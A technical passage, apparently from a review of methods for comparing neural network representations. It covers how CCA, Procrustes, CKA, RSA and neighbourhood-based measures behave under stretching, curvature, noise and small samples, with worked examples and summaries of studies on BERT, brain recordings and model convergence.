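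| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

SVCCA drops to 0 at a = 10 because the added motion accounts for just over 99% of the variance in Y. The truncation removes the original circle, and what remains of Y is uncorrelated with X.

At a = 1, linear CKA is below 1 because Y has two directions that X lacks. Variance cannot explain the lower score, since all four directions of Y then have equal variance. Mean CCA averages only over the directions of the narrower layer, so the extra two do not lower it. Comparing the version of Y with a = 1 to the version with a = 2 isolates the effect of variance. The two versions have the same four directions and differ only by a stretch, so mean CCA is 1, but linear CKA is 0.86.

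*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that copying a unit has a similar effect to stretching. For example, linear CKA is only 0.77 between a layer with two uncorrelated units of equal variance and a layer with ten copies of the first unit and one of the second, even though a later layer could extract exactly the same information from either.

### Should variance count?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should register when a representation is stretched along some directions. Their two CIFAR-10 networks had similar large principal components, which largely determine the distances between inputs. Stretching also affects training by gradient descent, the usual method, which in the linear case learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. A stretch therefore changes how the next layer learns, even though that layer could in principle undo it. A measure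 that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to networks that match only in their largest components and networks that match only in their smallest.

But small components can also carry information that a network needs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original layer. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between models trained from different random seeds. With linear CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components to reach this threshold. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the activations to recognise the sentiment of a sentence had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. With Procrustes,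 they reached the threshold after deleting about 85% of the components, when accuracy was 70%, and with PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

PWCCA did worse in their other test, which compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. With linear CKA, the seventh layer of a model was farther from its fourth or tenth layer than from the seventh layer of the other model. With Procrustes, layers of the same model had to be four or five apart before their distance exceeded the distance between the two seventh layers. Linear CKA's emphasis on large components therefore made it less sensitive to differences between seeds, but also less sensitive to the loss of useful information.

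### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis, or RSA, to neuroscience in 2008. RSA is a family of measures. As *ReSi* (2024) sets out, a researcher first chooses a way to compare two activation vectors and applies it to every pair of inputs, which gives N(N − 1)/2 numbers for each network. The researcher then chooses a way to compare the two lists:

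RSA = s(d_X, d_Y),

where d_X and d_Y are the lists and s is often Spearman's rank correlation. With that choice, a score of 1 means that both networks put all pairs of inputs in the same order from most to least similar, and a score of 0 means that the two orders have no correlation.

The distance used in RSA determines which transformations can change the score. Rotation leaves straight-line distances unchanged, and uniform scaling preserves their order. Another common distance is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, which is computed after subtracting each vector's average across the units. Rotation can change that average and therefore the RSA score, but reordering the units has no effect.

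For one choice of distance and comparison, RSA is the same as linear CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from squared straight-line distances. If K = XXᵀ, the squared distance between the activation vectors for inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

We can now centre the full matrix D by subtracting the average of each row and then the average of each column. The first step removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and the second removes Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j. Only −2K remains, because the rows and columns of K already average zero. The same happens in the other network, and the shared factor of −2 does not affect the cosine between the two centred matrices, so that cosine is linear CKA.

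Without centring, the scores can be much higher. Distances are never negative, so two lists of distances point in broadly similar directions even when the representations have little in common. Williams gives an example with three inputs in two dimensions where linear CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA, again using the cosine, is about 1/3. This is the lowest value uncentred RSA can take for three such points. For the two curves above with a = 2, uncentred RSA is about 0.78, compared with 0.24 for linear CKA.

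Williams's proof does not cover RSA with rank correlation, which is not strictly a linear measure. Suppose a straight line of length π is bent into a semicircle of radius 1. Two points that were a distance s apart are now 2 sin(s/2) apart, which increases with s over the whole range. The order of the pairwise distances therefore stays the same, so RSA with rank correlation gives the line and the semicircle a score of exactly 1, while linear CKA gives 0.97. If a longer line curls past a semicircle, its ends begin to approach each other, and the order of the distances changes.

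## How linear scores go wrong on curved representations

Bending a line into a semicircle lowers linear CKA only from 1 to 0.97, but greater differences in shape can cause much larger errors. Linear CKA can be exactly 0 for two networks that encode the same quantity, and almost 1 for two that stretch their inputs very differently.

### A score of zero for the same angle

Suppose two networks receive inputs that vary only in an angle t, spread evenly over a full turn. The activations at one layer of each network are

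A: (cos t, sin t)

B: (cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t).

Each point of B belongs to only one angle. The first two coordinates alone would confuse t with the opposite angle, t + π, but cos 3t and sin 3t change sign between the two. We can recover A from B with the formulas

cos t = cos 2t·cos 3t + sin 2t·sin 3t

sin t = cos 2t·sin 3t − sin 2t·cos 3t.

Distances along the two curves also agree, up to a constant factor. As t increases, the point in A moves at speed 1. B's coordinates change at rates −2 sin 2t, 2 cos 2t, −3 sin 3t and 3 cos 3t. The squares of these rates add up to 4 + 9 = 13 at every angle, so the point in B moves at a constant speed of √13, or about 3.6. The path between any two inputs is therefore √13 times as long in B as in A, and the two loops have the same intrinsic geometry apart from this scaling.

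Yet no coordinate of A correlates with any coordinate of B. The product of cos t and cos 2t, for example, is

cos t·cos 2t = ½(cos t + cos 3t),

and both terms on the right average zero over a full turn. The other seven products also split into waves that complete a whole number of cycles, so they average zero too. Every entry of XᵀY is therefore 0, and so are mean CCA, R² in both directions, Procrustes similarity and linear CKA. More data would not help, because the scores are already exactly 0 for any five or more evenly spaced angles.

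Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove a similar result for surfaces. They compare a flat strip with the same strip wound k times around a cylinder. Winding preserves all lengths along the strip, but the Procrustes similarity is

2/√(k²π² + 1),

which is 0.61 for one turn and 0.06 for ten. Their cylinder passes through itself, as they acknowledge, so with ten turns every point of it belongs to ten different inputs. Part of the low score is therefore deserved, since the wound strip has lost information. They note that a tightly wound Swiss roll would avoid the overlap. The two angle codes avoid it as well, and their scores are still 0.

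### Partial errors

Codes A and B are an extreme case because they have no waves in common. De and Chaudhuri analysed populations of head-direction cells with Gaussian tuning curves. Two such populations with different tuning widths contain the same waves in different proportions. If one width is one-fifth of the ring and the other is one-twentieth, De and Chaudhuri's formula for the variance of each wave gives a linear CKA of 0.75. If the second width is one-hundredth of the ring, linear CKA falls to 0.33.

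Without noise, all pairs of headings rank in the same order from closest to farthest in both populations, so RSA with rank correlation would give them a score of 1. Linear CKA is lower because it also depends on how quickly the distance between responses grows with the angle between headings. With narrow tuning, the responses to two headings 20 degrees apart are almost as far apart as the responses to opposite headings, while with broad tuning the distance keeps growing beyond 20 degrees.

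*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats this effect in general. Suppose that the distances in one network are an increasing function of those in the other, plus random deviations. When there are many inputs and both effects are small, the amount by which CKA falls short of 1 is approximately

(shortfall due to the function alone) + σ²/(2ς²),

where σ² is the variance of the deviations and ς² measures the overall spread of the distances. Even with no deviations at all, the first term remains. Two networks can therefore agree on every input's nearest neighbours and still fail a test that requires a high CKA.

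### A near-perfect score for different lengths

For the opposite error, let one layer place its inputs on a flat sheet and another place them on a sheet with fine ripples:

flat: (u, v)

rippled: (u, v, 0.05·sin 100u),

where u and v are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The ripples rise and fall about 32 times across the sheet. A small step of size s in u has length s on the flat sheet, but on the rippled sheet its length is

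s·√(1 + 25cos² 100u),

because the slope of the ripple is 5cos 100u. This length varies between s and 5.1s and averages 3.4s. A step in v has length s on both sheets. The rippled sheet could be pressed flat without stretching, like corrugated iron, but it would then be a rectangle 6.8 long and 2 wide instead of a square. The same inputs would lie at very different distances from one another.

The linear scores barely change. Mean CCA is 1, because the rippled sheet contains both coordinates of the flat one. Linear CKA is about 0.999996, Procrustes similarity is 0.999, and R² for predicting the rippled sheet from the flat one is 0.998.

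The ripple has little effect on these scores because it accounts for little of the variance. The variance is 1/3 for each of u and v and 0.00125 (0.05²/2) for the ripple. The stretching depends on the ripple's slope, which stays the same if we halve the height and double the number of ripples. The ripple's variance depends on the square of its height, so this change cuts it to a quarter. Repeating the change brings the scores as close to 1 as we like.

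In Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's version of this error, the waves lie within the plane and become so steep that the sheet folds over itself and different inputs land on the same point. The error does not depend on such folding, since it also occurs with the rippled sheet.

The ripple could also matter to the rest of the network, because a single unit in the next layer could use the third coordinate to divide the inputs into about 64 narrow stripes, depending on whether sin 100u is positive or negative. No weighted sum of u and v could do this. The high score is therefore misleading even if we only care about what the next layer can extract in one linear step. The zero score for the two angle codes is correct by that standard.

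*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, and found a similar contrast between overall shape and fine detail. Linear CKA indicated that this training largely preserved the overall shape of the representations, but many inputs had different nearest neighbours afterwards.

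The researchers then trained both versions of each model to produce embeddings, vectors that represent a text for search and classification. Across four pairs of models and three sets of benchmarks, the average scores within a pair differed by at most 0.67 points. Linear CKA did not detect some real changes, but those changes made little difference to these tasks. The study did not measure curvature, so ripples are only one possible explanation.

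### When curvature matters

A linear similarity measure's score depends on the map from each input's point in one representation to its point in the other. When this map is linear, the score follows from which transformations the measure ignores, however curved the representations are. When the map is nonlinear, any of the measures can give too low a score.

| Pair of representations | Map between them | Mean CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
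|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll and a rotated copy | Rotation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle and an ellipse stretched threefold | Other linear map | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Ring codes with tuning widths of 1/5 and 1/100, without noise | Other linear map | 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Flat strip and the same strip wound once into a cylinder | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Angle codes A and B | Nonlinear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
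| Flat and rippled sheets | Nonlinear | 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Curvature therefore lowers the score only when the two representations are curved differently and that difference accounts for enough of the variance.

Linear scores can also go wrong without curvature. Suppose two layers each place their inputs along a straight line, one at x and the other at x³, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both layers put the inputs in the same order, but the linear CKA between them is 0.84, and it falls to 0.47 if x⁹ replaces x³. The scores are below 1 because the layers space their inputs differently, which no linear map can correct.

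High scores between trained networks show that they often bend their representations in similar ways, at least in the directions that most affect the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear CKA consistently matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, and could also match layers across different architectures. Curvature evidently did not prevent a good linear match in the largest principal components, but the smaller ones could still differ as much as they do between the flat and rippled sheets.

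### Too few inputs

Linear CKA can be too high when a layer has many more units than there are inputs. Unrelated vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two different inputs' activation vectors is small compared with the dot product of each vector with itself. XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the matrices of these dot products for the two layers, therefore both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, whatever the layers encode. This shared pattern raises the CKA score.

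For two matrices of unrelated random numbers, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation by Smilde and colleagues that is equivalent to

linear CKA ≈ 1/√((1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂)),

where N is the number of inputs and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of units. With 720 inputs and 100,000 units in each layer, the formula gives 0.99. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in one layer, it gives 0.07 if the other layer has 10 units, 0.50 if it has 1,024 and 0.71 if it has 250,000. A researcher who compared one brain area with successive layers of a network could therefore find a trend that reflected only the widths of the layers.

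Kornblith and colleagues updated their 2019 paper to add a debiased version of CKA that corrects for this effect. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on human brain recordings and two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields. They also shuffled the brain responses so that each was paired with the wrong image.

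Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when random numbers replaced the brain data. With the fMRI data, correctly paired responses scored only slightly higher than shuffled ones, and with the MEG data there was no difference. Debiased CKA gave scores of about 0 for random and shuffled data. Its scores were small but positive for correctly paired fMRI responses, and it showed no similarity in the MEG data. Shuffling is therefore a useful check on a high score. If the score hardly drops when the inputs no longer match, it is weak evidence of what the two systems have in common.

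### Too few recorded units

Recording only some of the units, by contrast, makes the score too low. This is mainly a problem in neuroscience, because researchers can record every unit of an artificial network but only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area.

Suppose the activity of a large population spreads equally over fifty uncorrelated directions, and each recorded neuron is a random mixture of them. Linear CKA between the whole population and a sample of 20 of its own neurons is only about 0.53, because a small sample overrepresents some directions by chance and nearly misses others.

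Kang and colleagues developed a theory of this error for populations whose variance declines steadily from one principal component to the next, as it often does in the brain. With few neurons, the measured components become mixtures of the true ones, and the smaller components are distorted most. In simulations where two populations had identical representations, so that the correct CKA and CCA were both 1, small samples gave scores well below 1.

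The error can also change which of two models appears more similar to the brain. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain area and two models, using 200 stimuli and 30 recorded neurons. The first model matched the brain area mainly in its three largest components, and the second matched it mainly in the next three. They compared ten components of each using a version of SVCCA. The second model was more similar to the full population, but the first scored higher on the 30-neuron sample.

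They also devised a correction that estimates the score for the whole population. They applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, an area of the visual cortex. The corrected scores were consistently higher than the measured ones, and some models rose relative to others. The correction depends on an assumption about how variance declines across components, and the true scores for the full brain area are unknown.

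### Outliers and shifted groups

Linear CKA gives great weight to inputs far from the average because their dot products are large. Suppose a layer spreads 1,000 inputs equally over ten uncorrelated directions. An exact copy of this representation has a linear CKA of 1 with the original. If we move one input in the copy by 100 standard deviations along one direction, the score drops to about 0.28, although the other 999 inputs have not changed. If we instead move the same input this far in two unrelated representations, their score rises from nearly 0 to about 0.77.

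If a flat boundary separates one category of inputs from the rest, moving that category's representations farther from the boundary changes the dot products but leaves every classification the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that CKA was often easy to manipulate without substantially changing what the network did. Moving a category in this way doesn't require curvature, since the groups of points can be flat.

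A researcher can check for outliers by removing the inputs farthest from the average and recalculating the score. Shifted groups are harder to detect this way, but comparing scores within single categories removes the effect of distances between categories.

### A few dominant directions

High-variance directions can hide large differences even when the representations are flat and there are no outliers. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, one with half the variance and the other 99 sharing the rest equally. If we delete those 99, linear CKA between the original layer and what remains is still 0.995, while Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71.

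For the same reason, linear CKA changed little at first as BERT's smaller principal components were deleted. Ding and colleagues then ran a larger set of tests. For each measure, they calculated the rank correlation between the distance between two representations and the difference in their accuracy on a task. When they varied the number of components deleted from BERT models, the correlation was 0.75 for linear CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA.

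The order was different when the representations came from different layers. On the same sentiment recognition task, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.91, Procrustes 0.89 and PWCCA 0.83.

In another test, Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their final training stage. The models performed similarly on familiar kinds of sentences, but their accuracy on unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The correlation between representational distance and difference in accuracy was 0.46 for linear CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. In harder tests, where the models also differed in the seed of their earlier training, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25. Some differences in behaviour are therefore hard to detect with any of these measures.

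Unequal variance can also make the score too low. *Contravariance Theory* proves that linear CKA can come arbitrarily close to 0 for layers that support exactly the same function. For example, suppose one layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and another has the same units plus extra copies of one of them. As the number of copies grows, linear CKA between the layers approaches 0.1, while CCA stays at 1. A large gap between the two scores can therefore be a sign that the layers distribute variance differently, provided there are enough inputs for CCA to be reliable.

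### Testing for a nonlinear match

If the score is still low after these checks, a researcher can test for a nonlinear match by predicting one representation from the other, first with linear regression and then with a more flexible method. For the two angle codes, linear regression fails completely, but adding squares, cubes and products of A's coordinates allows a perfect prediction of B. The researcher has to measure accuracy on inputs not used for fitting, because a flexible method can match even unrelated representations on the inputs used to fit it.

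If a nonlinear method fits much better than linear regression, the linear score missed a real correspondence between the two representations. Neither representation has to be curved for this to happen, since the result would be the same if both were straight lines, with inputs placed at x on one and x³ on the other. If the nonlinear method does not fit better, a correspondence may still exist that the method lacks the flexibility or the data to find.

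## Comparing which inputs are neighbours

Neighbourhood measures check whether the inputs closest to each other in one representation are also closest in the other. They can detect a nonlinear match between two representations without fitting a map from one to the other.

Bending mostly preserves these lists of neighbours for the same reason it has little effect on TwoNN. Over short distances, the straight line between two points is almost as long as the path along the manifold. If two networks bend the same manifold differently but preserve distances along it, their straight-line distances between nearby points nearly agree, so each point's neighbours come in nearly the same order from nearest to farthest.

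The order can still change if another part of the manifold lies close by, as in the layers of a tightly wound Swiss roll. It can also change if one network stretches the manifold more in one direction than in another, because this changes which points are nearest even at very short range. Uneven stretching can therefore affect neighbourhood measures even when bending does not.

### Overlap, ranks and kernels

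The simplest of these measures is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, a researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each representation and calculates the share that appears on both lists. The score is this share averaged over all N inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations score k/(N − 1) on average. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01. This average does not depend on how many units the layers have, whereas extra units can inflate linear CKA.

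Information Imbalance, which Glielmo and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses ranks instead of shared lists. Its formula is

Δ(A → B) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ rank_B(i, j),

where the sum pairs every input i with its nearest neighbour j in representation A. The rank is 1 if j is also i's nearest neighbour in B, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on up to N − 1. If the nearest neighbours always agree, Δ is 2/(N − 1), which is close to 0. If the representations are unrelated, the ranks average about N/2 and Δ is close to 1. Low values therefore mean a close match.

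Information Imbalance (Δ) can differ between the two directions, because one layer may predict another much better than the reverse. Suppose one layer places 1,000 inputs at random on a square sheet with coordinates (u, v), and another keeps only u. Close neighbours on the sheet also have similar values of u, so Δ from the sheet to the line is about 0.04. But two inputs with almost the same u can have very different values of v, so Δ from the line to the sheet is about 0.56.

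Umar and Laio devised a related measure, Conditional Copula Entropy (CCE), because they could calculate it exactly for simple networks. To estimate it, they find each input's nearest neighbour in A, look up that neighbour's rank in B, and sort the N ranks into M equal bins, where M is about √N. If pₘ is the share of ranks in bin m,

CCE(A → B) ≈ log M + Σ pₘ log pₘ.

For unrelated representations, every share is about 1/M and CCE is about 0. If the nearest neighbours always agree, all the ranks fall in the first bin and CCE reaches its maximum of log M, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 inputs. A high CCE usually means a close match, but the formula measures how concentrated the ranks are, not whether they are low. CCE would therefore also be high in the odd case where nearest neighbours in A were always among the farthest points in B.

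Gaussian-kernel CKA keeps the formula for linear CKA but replaces each dot product with

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between the activation vectors for inputs i and j. The kernel equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as their distance grows beyond σ, the bandwidth. Unlike the other three measures, it depends on the distances themselves and not only on their order.

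The bandwidth σ determines what the score measures. If σ is much larger than every distance, the kernel is approximately 1 − dᵢⱼ²/(2σ²). Centring removes the 1 and leaves the squared distances, so the score approaches linear CKA. If σ is much smaller than the distance between nearest neighbours, each matrix has ones on its diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. Two such matrices match regardless of what the layers encode, so the score approaches 1. The score tests whether the same inputs are neighbours in both layers only when σ lies between these extremes.

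### Scores for the two angle codes

The angle codes A, (cos t, sin t), and B, (cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t), have a score of 0 on every linear measure. In both codes, the distance between two inputs depends only on the angle δ between them. The squared distances are

A: 2 − 2cos δ

B: 4 − 2cos 2δ − 2cos 3δ.

The distance in A grows until δ reaches 180 degrees. In B it grows until δ is about 69 degrees, shrinks until about 134 degrees and then grows a little again. Two inputs about 134 degrees apart are as close in B as two inputs 27.4 degrees apart. Every input closer than 27.4 degrees, which is 15% of the total, therefore has the same rank in both codes. With 1,000 inputs, the overlap is a perfect 1 for neighbourhoods of up to about 150. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both codes, so Information Imbalance and CCE also indicate a perfect match in both directions.

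Larger neighbourhoods lower the overlap. The nearest third of the inputs in A are those within 60 degrees. In B they are those within 30 degrees and those between 120 and 150 degrees away. A and B share half of these neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5, compared with 0.33 expected by chance.

Gaussian-kernel CKA depends on scale in the same way. Paths in B are √13 times as long as those in A, so the bandwidths below are √13 times as large for B.

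| Bandwidth for A (circle of radius 1) | Gaussian-kernel CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

Neighbourhood measures can also show when a linear score is too high. Linear CKA between the flat and rippled sheets was 0.999996. With 1,000 inputs, nearest neighbours on the flat sheet are about 0.03 apart, but the ripple can separate them by up to 0.1 in the third coordinate. Many inputs therefore have different nearest neighbours on the rippled sheet.

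### Noise, training data and alignment

Umar and Laio used CCE in their study of noise and training data. Besides curvature, they avoided CKA and SVCCA because CKA is biased when there are few inputs, and both measures are inaccurate when researchers record few neurons. They also saw an advantage in a measure that can give different values for comparing representation A to B and B to A.

In their simplest experiment, each training example has 200 input values, and the target is a weighted sum of these values plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. They trained pairs of two-layer networks with no nonlinearity, gave each network its own examples, and compared the hidden layers on 10,000 test inputs. When training starts from small weights, the hidden layer of such a network in effect holds a single number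 for each input. If these numbers have correlation ρ between the two networks, then

CCE = −½ log(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ².

Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input values. For large networks, they derive

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1,

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1.

With an SNR of 5, ρ is 0.36 at α = 0.5, 0 at α = 1, 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 10. It is lowest at the interpolation threshold, α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Near this threshold, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, so a little noise produces large errors in the learned weights. The noise differs between the networks, so their weights end up unrelated. The derivation assumes that the two training sets have the same principal components, but its results agreed with the average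 of 50 simulated experiments.

A linear measure would also show this result. For two representations that each hold one number per input, linear CKA equals ρ², so it rises and falls with CCE. The choice of measure could matter only in the nonlinear networks, where Umar and Laio did not use CKA.

They then added a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative activations to zero, and reduced the hidden layer to 20 units. Alignment again rose with the SNR and dipped sharply when the number of examples was close to the number of weights, though it did not fall to zero. They also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10 or smaller subsets, using random labels instead of noise. Alignment fell as they randomised more labels and was lowest near the interpolation threshold. However, the two networks in each pair started from the same initial weights, which may have made them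 more alike than fully independent networks.

Alignment was a poor guide to generalisation. In the synthetic tasks, networks trained with ample data had the same error at different SNRs but were more closely aligned when the SNR was higher. With very little data, networks with a higher SNR were more closely aligned but had larger errors. The two are still connected, because error peaks near the threshold where alignment is lowest.

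Umar and Laio also trained a linear and a ReLU network on the same examples. The linear network usually had the smaller error, as expected when the true rule is linear. But neighbours in the ReLU network predicted neighbours in the linear network better than the reverse, so Umar and Laio conclude that the ReLU network had learned a more informative representation. A symmetric measure such as CKA cannot detect this difference. As with the sheet and the line, the reason may be that the linear network's hidden layer can hold little besides the predicted value. The extra information in the ReLU network is not necessarily useful for the task.

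### Correlation from intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension can itself serve as a measure of correspondence. Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, join each input's two activation vectors end to end and estimate the dimension of the combined data. If the representations are unrelated, their dimensions add up. If one determines the other, joining them adds no new coordinates. With X⊕Y for the joined data, the coefficient is

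IdCor = (ID(X) + ID(Y) − ID(X⊕Y)) / max(ID(X), ID(Y)).

The formula comes from information theory, with dimension in place of entropy. The two angle codes each have an ID of 1, as does the closed curve they form together, so the coefficient is (1 + 1 − 1)/1 = 1.

Basile and colleagues add a permutation test to check whether a coefficient could be due to chance. They shuffle the pairing between the two representations, usually 100 times, and estimate the joint dimension after each shuffle. If L of the S shuffled estimates are lower than the original one, the p-value is (L + 1)/(S + 1). With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

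They tested the coefficient on the x and y coordinates of 5,000 points along a spiral. The squared linear correlation was 0.01, while IdCor was 0.98. They then compared the features of nine image networks on 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The average IdCor between different networks was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for linear CKA and 0.44 for Gaussian-kernel CKA.

IdCor differed most from the other measures on paired images and text. The comparison on N24News, a collection of news photographs and captions, covered five image encoders and five text encoders. IdCor averaged 0.66 over all pairs of different encoders, while the averages for SVCCA, both forms of CKA and distance correlation were between 0.25 and 0.29. These other measures were high only when both encoders were for images or both were for text. Two further collections of captioned images gave similar results.

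Basile and colleagues suggest that CKA misses the link between images and text because the link is strongly nonlinear. But they also cite studies in which a linear map between image and text encoders usually preserved enough information for classification. CKA can be low even when such a map exists, so the low scores are not clear evidence that the manifolds curve differently.

#### Does estimator bias matter?

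TwoNN underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, so IdCor can be too high. When two representations are unrelated, the joined data has a higher dimension than either one alone. TwoNN can then underestimate the joined dimension by more than it underestimates the other two combined, which makes IdCor positive when it should be 0. For ImageNet features that were randomly shuffled to make them unrelated, IdCor averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.10 to 0.39 across networks.

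The coefficient can also be too low. In a synthetic test, four variables completely determined four others through sines and cosines, so the correct coefficient was 1. TwoNN estimated the joint dimension at 4.88 instead of 4, which gave a coefficient of 0.67. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave 0.38.

The permutation test is more robust because shuffling leaves each representation unchanged and the estimator has much the same bias before and after. For the shuffled ImageNet features, p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.99, so the test rarely came close to a false positive. Bias therefore does little to weaken the evidence that image and text representations are related, but it makes 0.66 an unreliable measure of how closely they are related.

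Basile and colleagues passed MNIST digits through fifteen layers with random weights and found an IdCor above 0.75 between the input and the last layer, however nonlinear they made the units. They acknowledge that this insensitivity to nonlinearity makes IdCor less informative about geometry. Even if estimated accurately, a high IdCor between two image networks may show only that both retain most of the information in the photographs. A high value does not require agreement on individual images either. When Basile and colleagues paired each image's features with the same network's features for another image of the same category, IdCor still averaged 0.62.

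### Whether models converge

The choice of measure also matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues reported this trend with both global measures, such as CKA, and neighbourhood measures.

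Gröger and colleagues argue that two side effects of model size distort the comparison. Larger models have wider layers, which raise CKA when there are few inputs. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher the highest score will be by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest. They repeat this several hundred times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

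(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, but remains 0.49 if τ is 0.02.

They applied this to 1,024 captioned images, using three families of language models and five families of image models, which gave 204 model pairs. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image models. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs.

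| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for local convergence is strong, since calibration barely changes the trend, but the evidence against global convergence is weaker. A correlation of 0.45 is well below 0.86 but not zero, and nearly all the image and language models still had more global similarity than chance would produce. Calibration mostly removed the increase in this similarity with capability.

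They also claim that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that Gaussian-kernel CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1 gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores of about 0. These scores would also be expected if the bandwidth were smaller than the distance between nearest neighbours, and the test could not then detect agreement about distances even if it existed. At bandwidths of 0.5 and above, the models showed significant similarity, though it no longer rose steadily with capability.

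None of this shows that curvature causes the disagreement between local and global measures. Two flat representations that stretch their inputs differently, or arrange the same clusters differently, could also share neighbours and have a low CKA.

Linear measures can find convergence, as *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* reports for image models. The researchers reduced each model's features to 300 principal components, used linear regression to predict one model's components from another's, and calculated R² on held-out images. Using the same number of components for every model and scoring on held-out images limits the effect of width. R² was higher between models with higher ImageNet accuracy.

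The same study estimated intrinsic dimension with the Levina–Bickel method. Models with lower estimates were more accurate, aligned more closely with the most accurate model and better predicted fMRI responses in the human visual cortex. These relationships weakened as the neighbourhoods used for the estimates grew. They also held, less strongly, across four types of architecture.

The researchers suggest that low local dimension explains the convergence, but models that were larger or trained on more data had lower ID, higher accuracy and closer alignment. Scale could therefore produce all three without low dimension causing the convergence. The result also fits poorly with the argument against linear comparison. If low-dimensional manifolds bent in very different ways, linear regression should predict one from another poorly, but among these models it predicted best where the estimated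 dimension was lowest.

### When the nearest neighbours are far away

The case for neighbourhood measures depends on neighbours being close enough that the manifold between them is almost straight. They may not be when the intrinsic dimension (ID) is high, which is also a problem for TwoNN. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where the estimated ID is about 18, a few thousand images are too far apart to guarantee that bending doesn't affect which ones are neighbours. Halving the distance between neighbours would take about 262,000 (2¹⁸) times as many images.

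Noise can change which inputs are neighbours when the inputs are close together. Suppose two networks both place 1,000 evenly spaced inputs on a circle of radius 1, each with its own random noise of standard deviation 0.02 in both coordinates. The noise lowers linear CKA only from 1 to 0.998. But an input's ten nearest neighbours on the clean circle all lie within about 0.03 of it, so the noise changes many of them. Increasing the number of neighbours, k, makes the overlap between the two networks' neighbour sets steadier, but it also includes points far enough away for curvature to matter. A researcher can look for a range of k over which the overlap, compared with its value for shuffled inputs, stays roughly the same.

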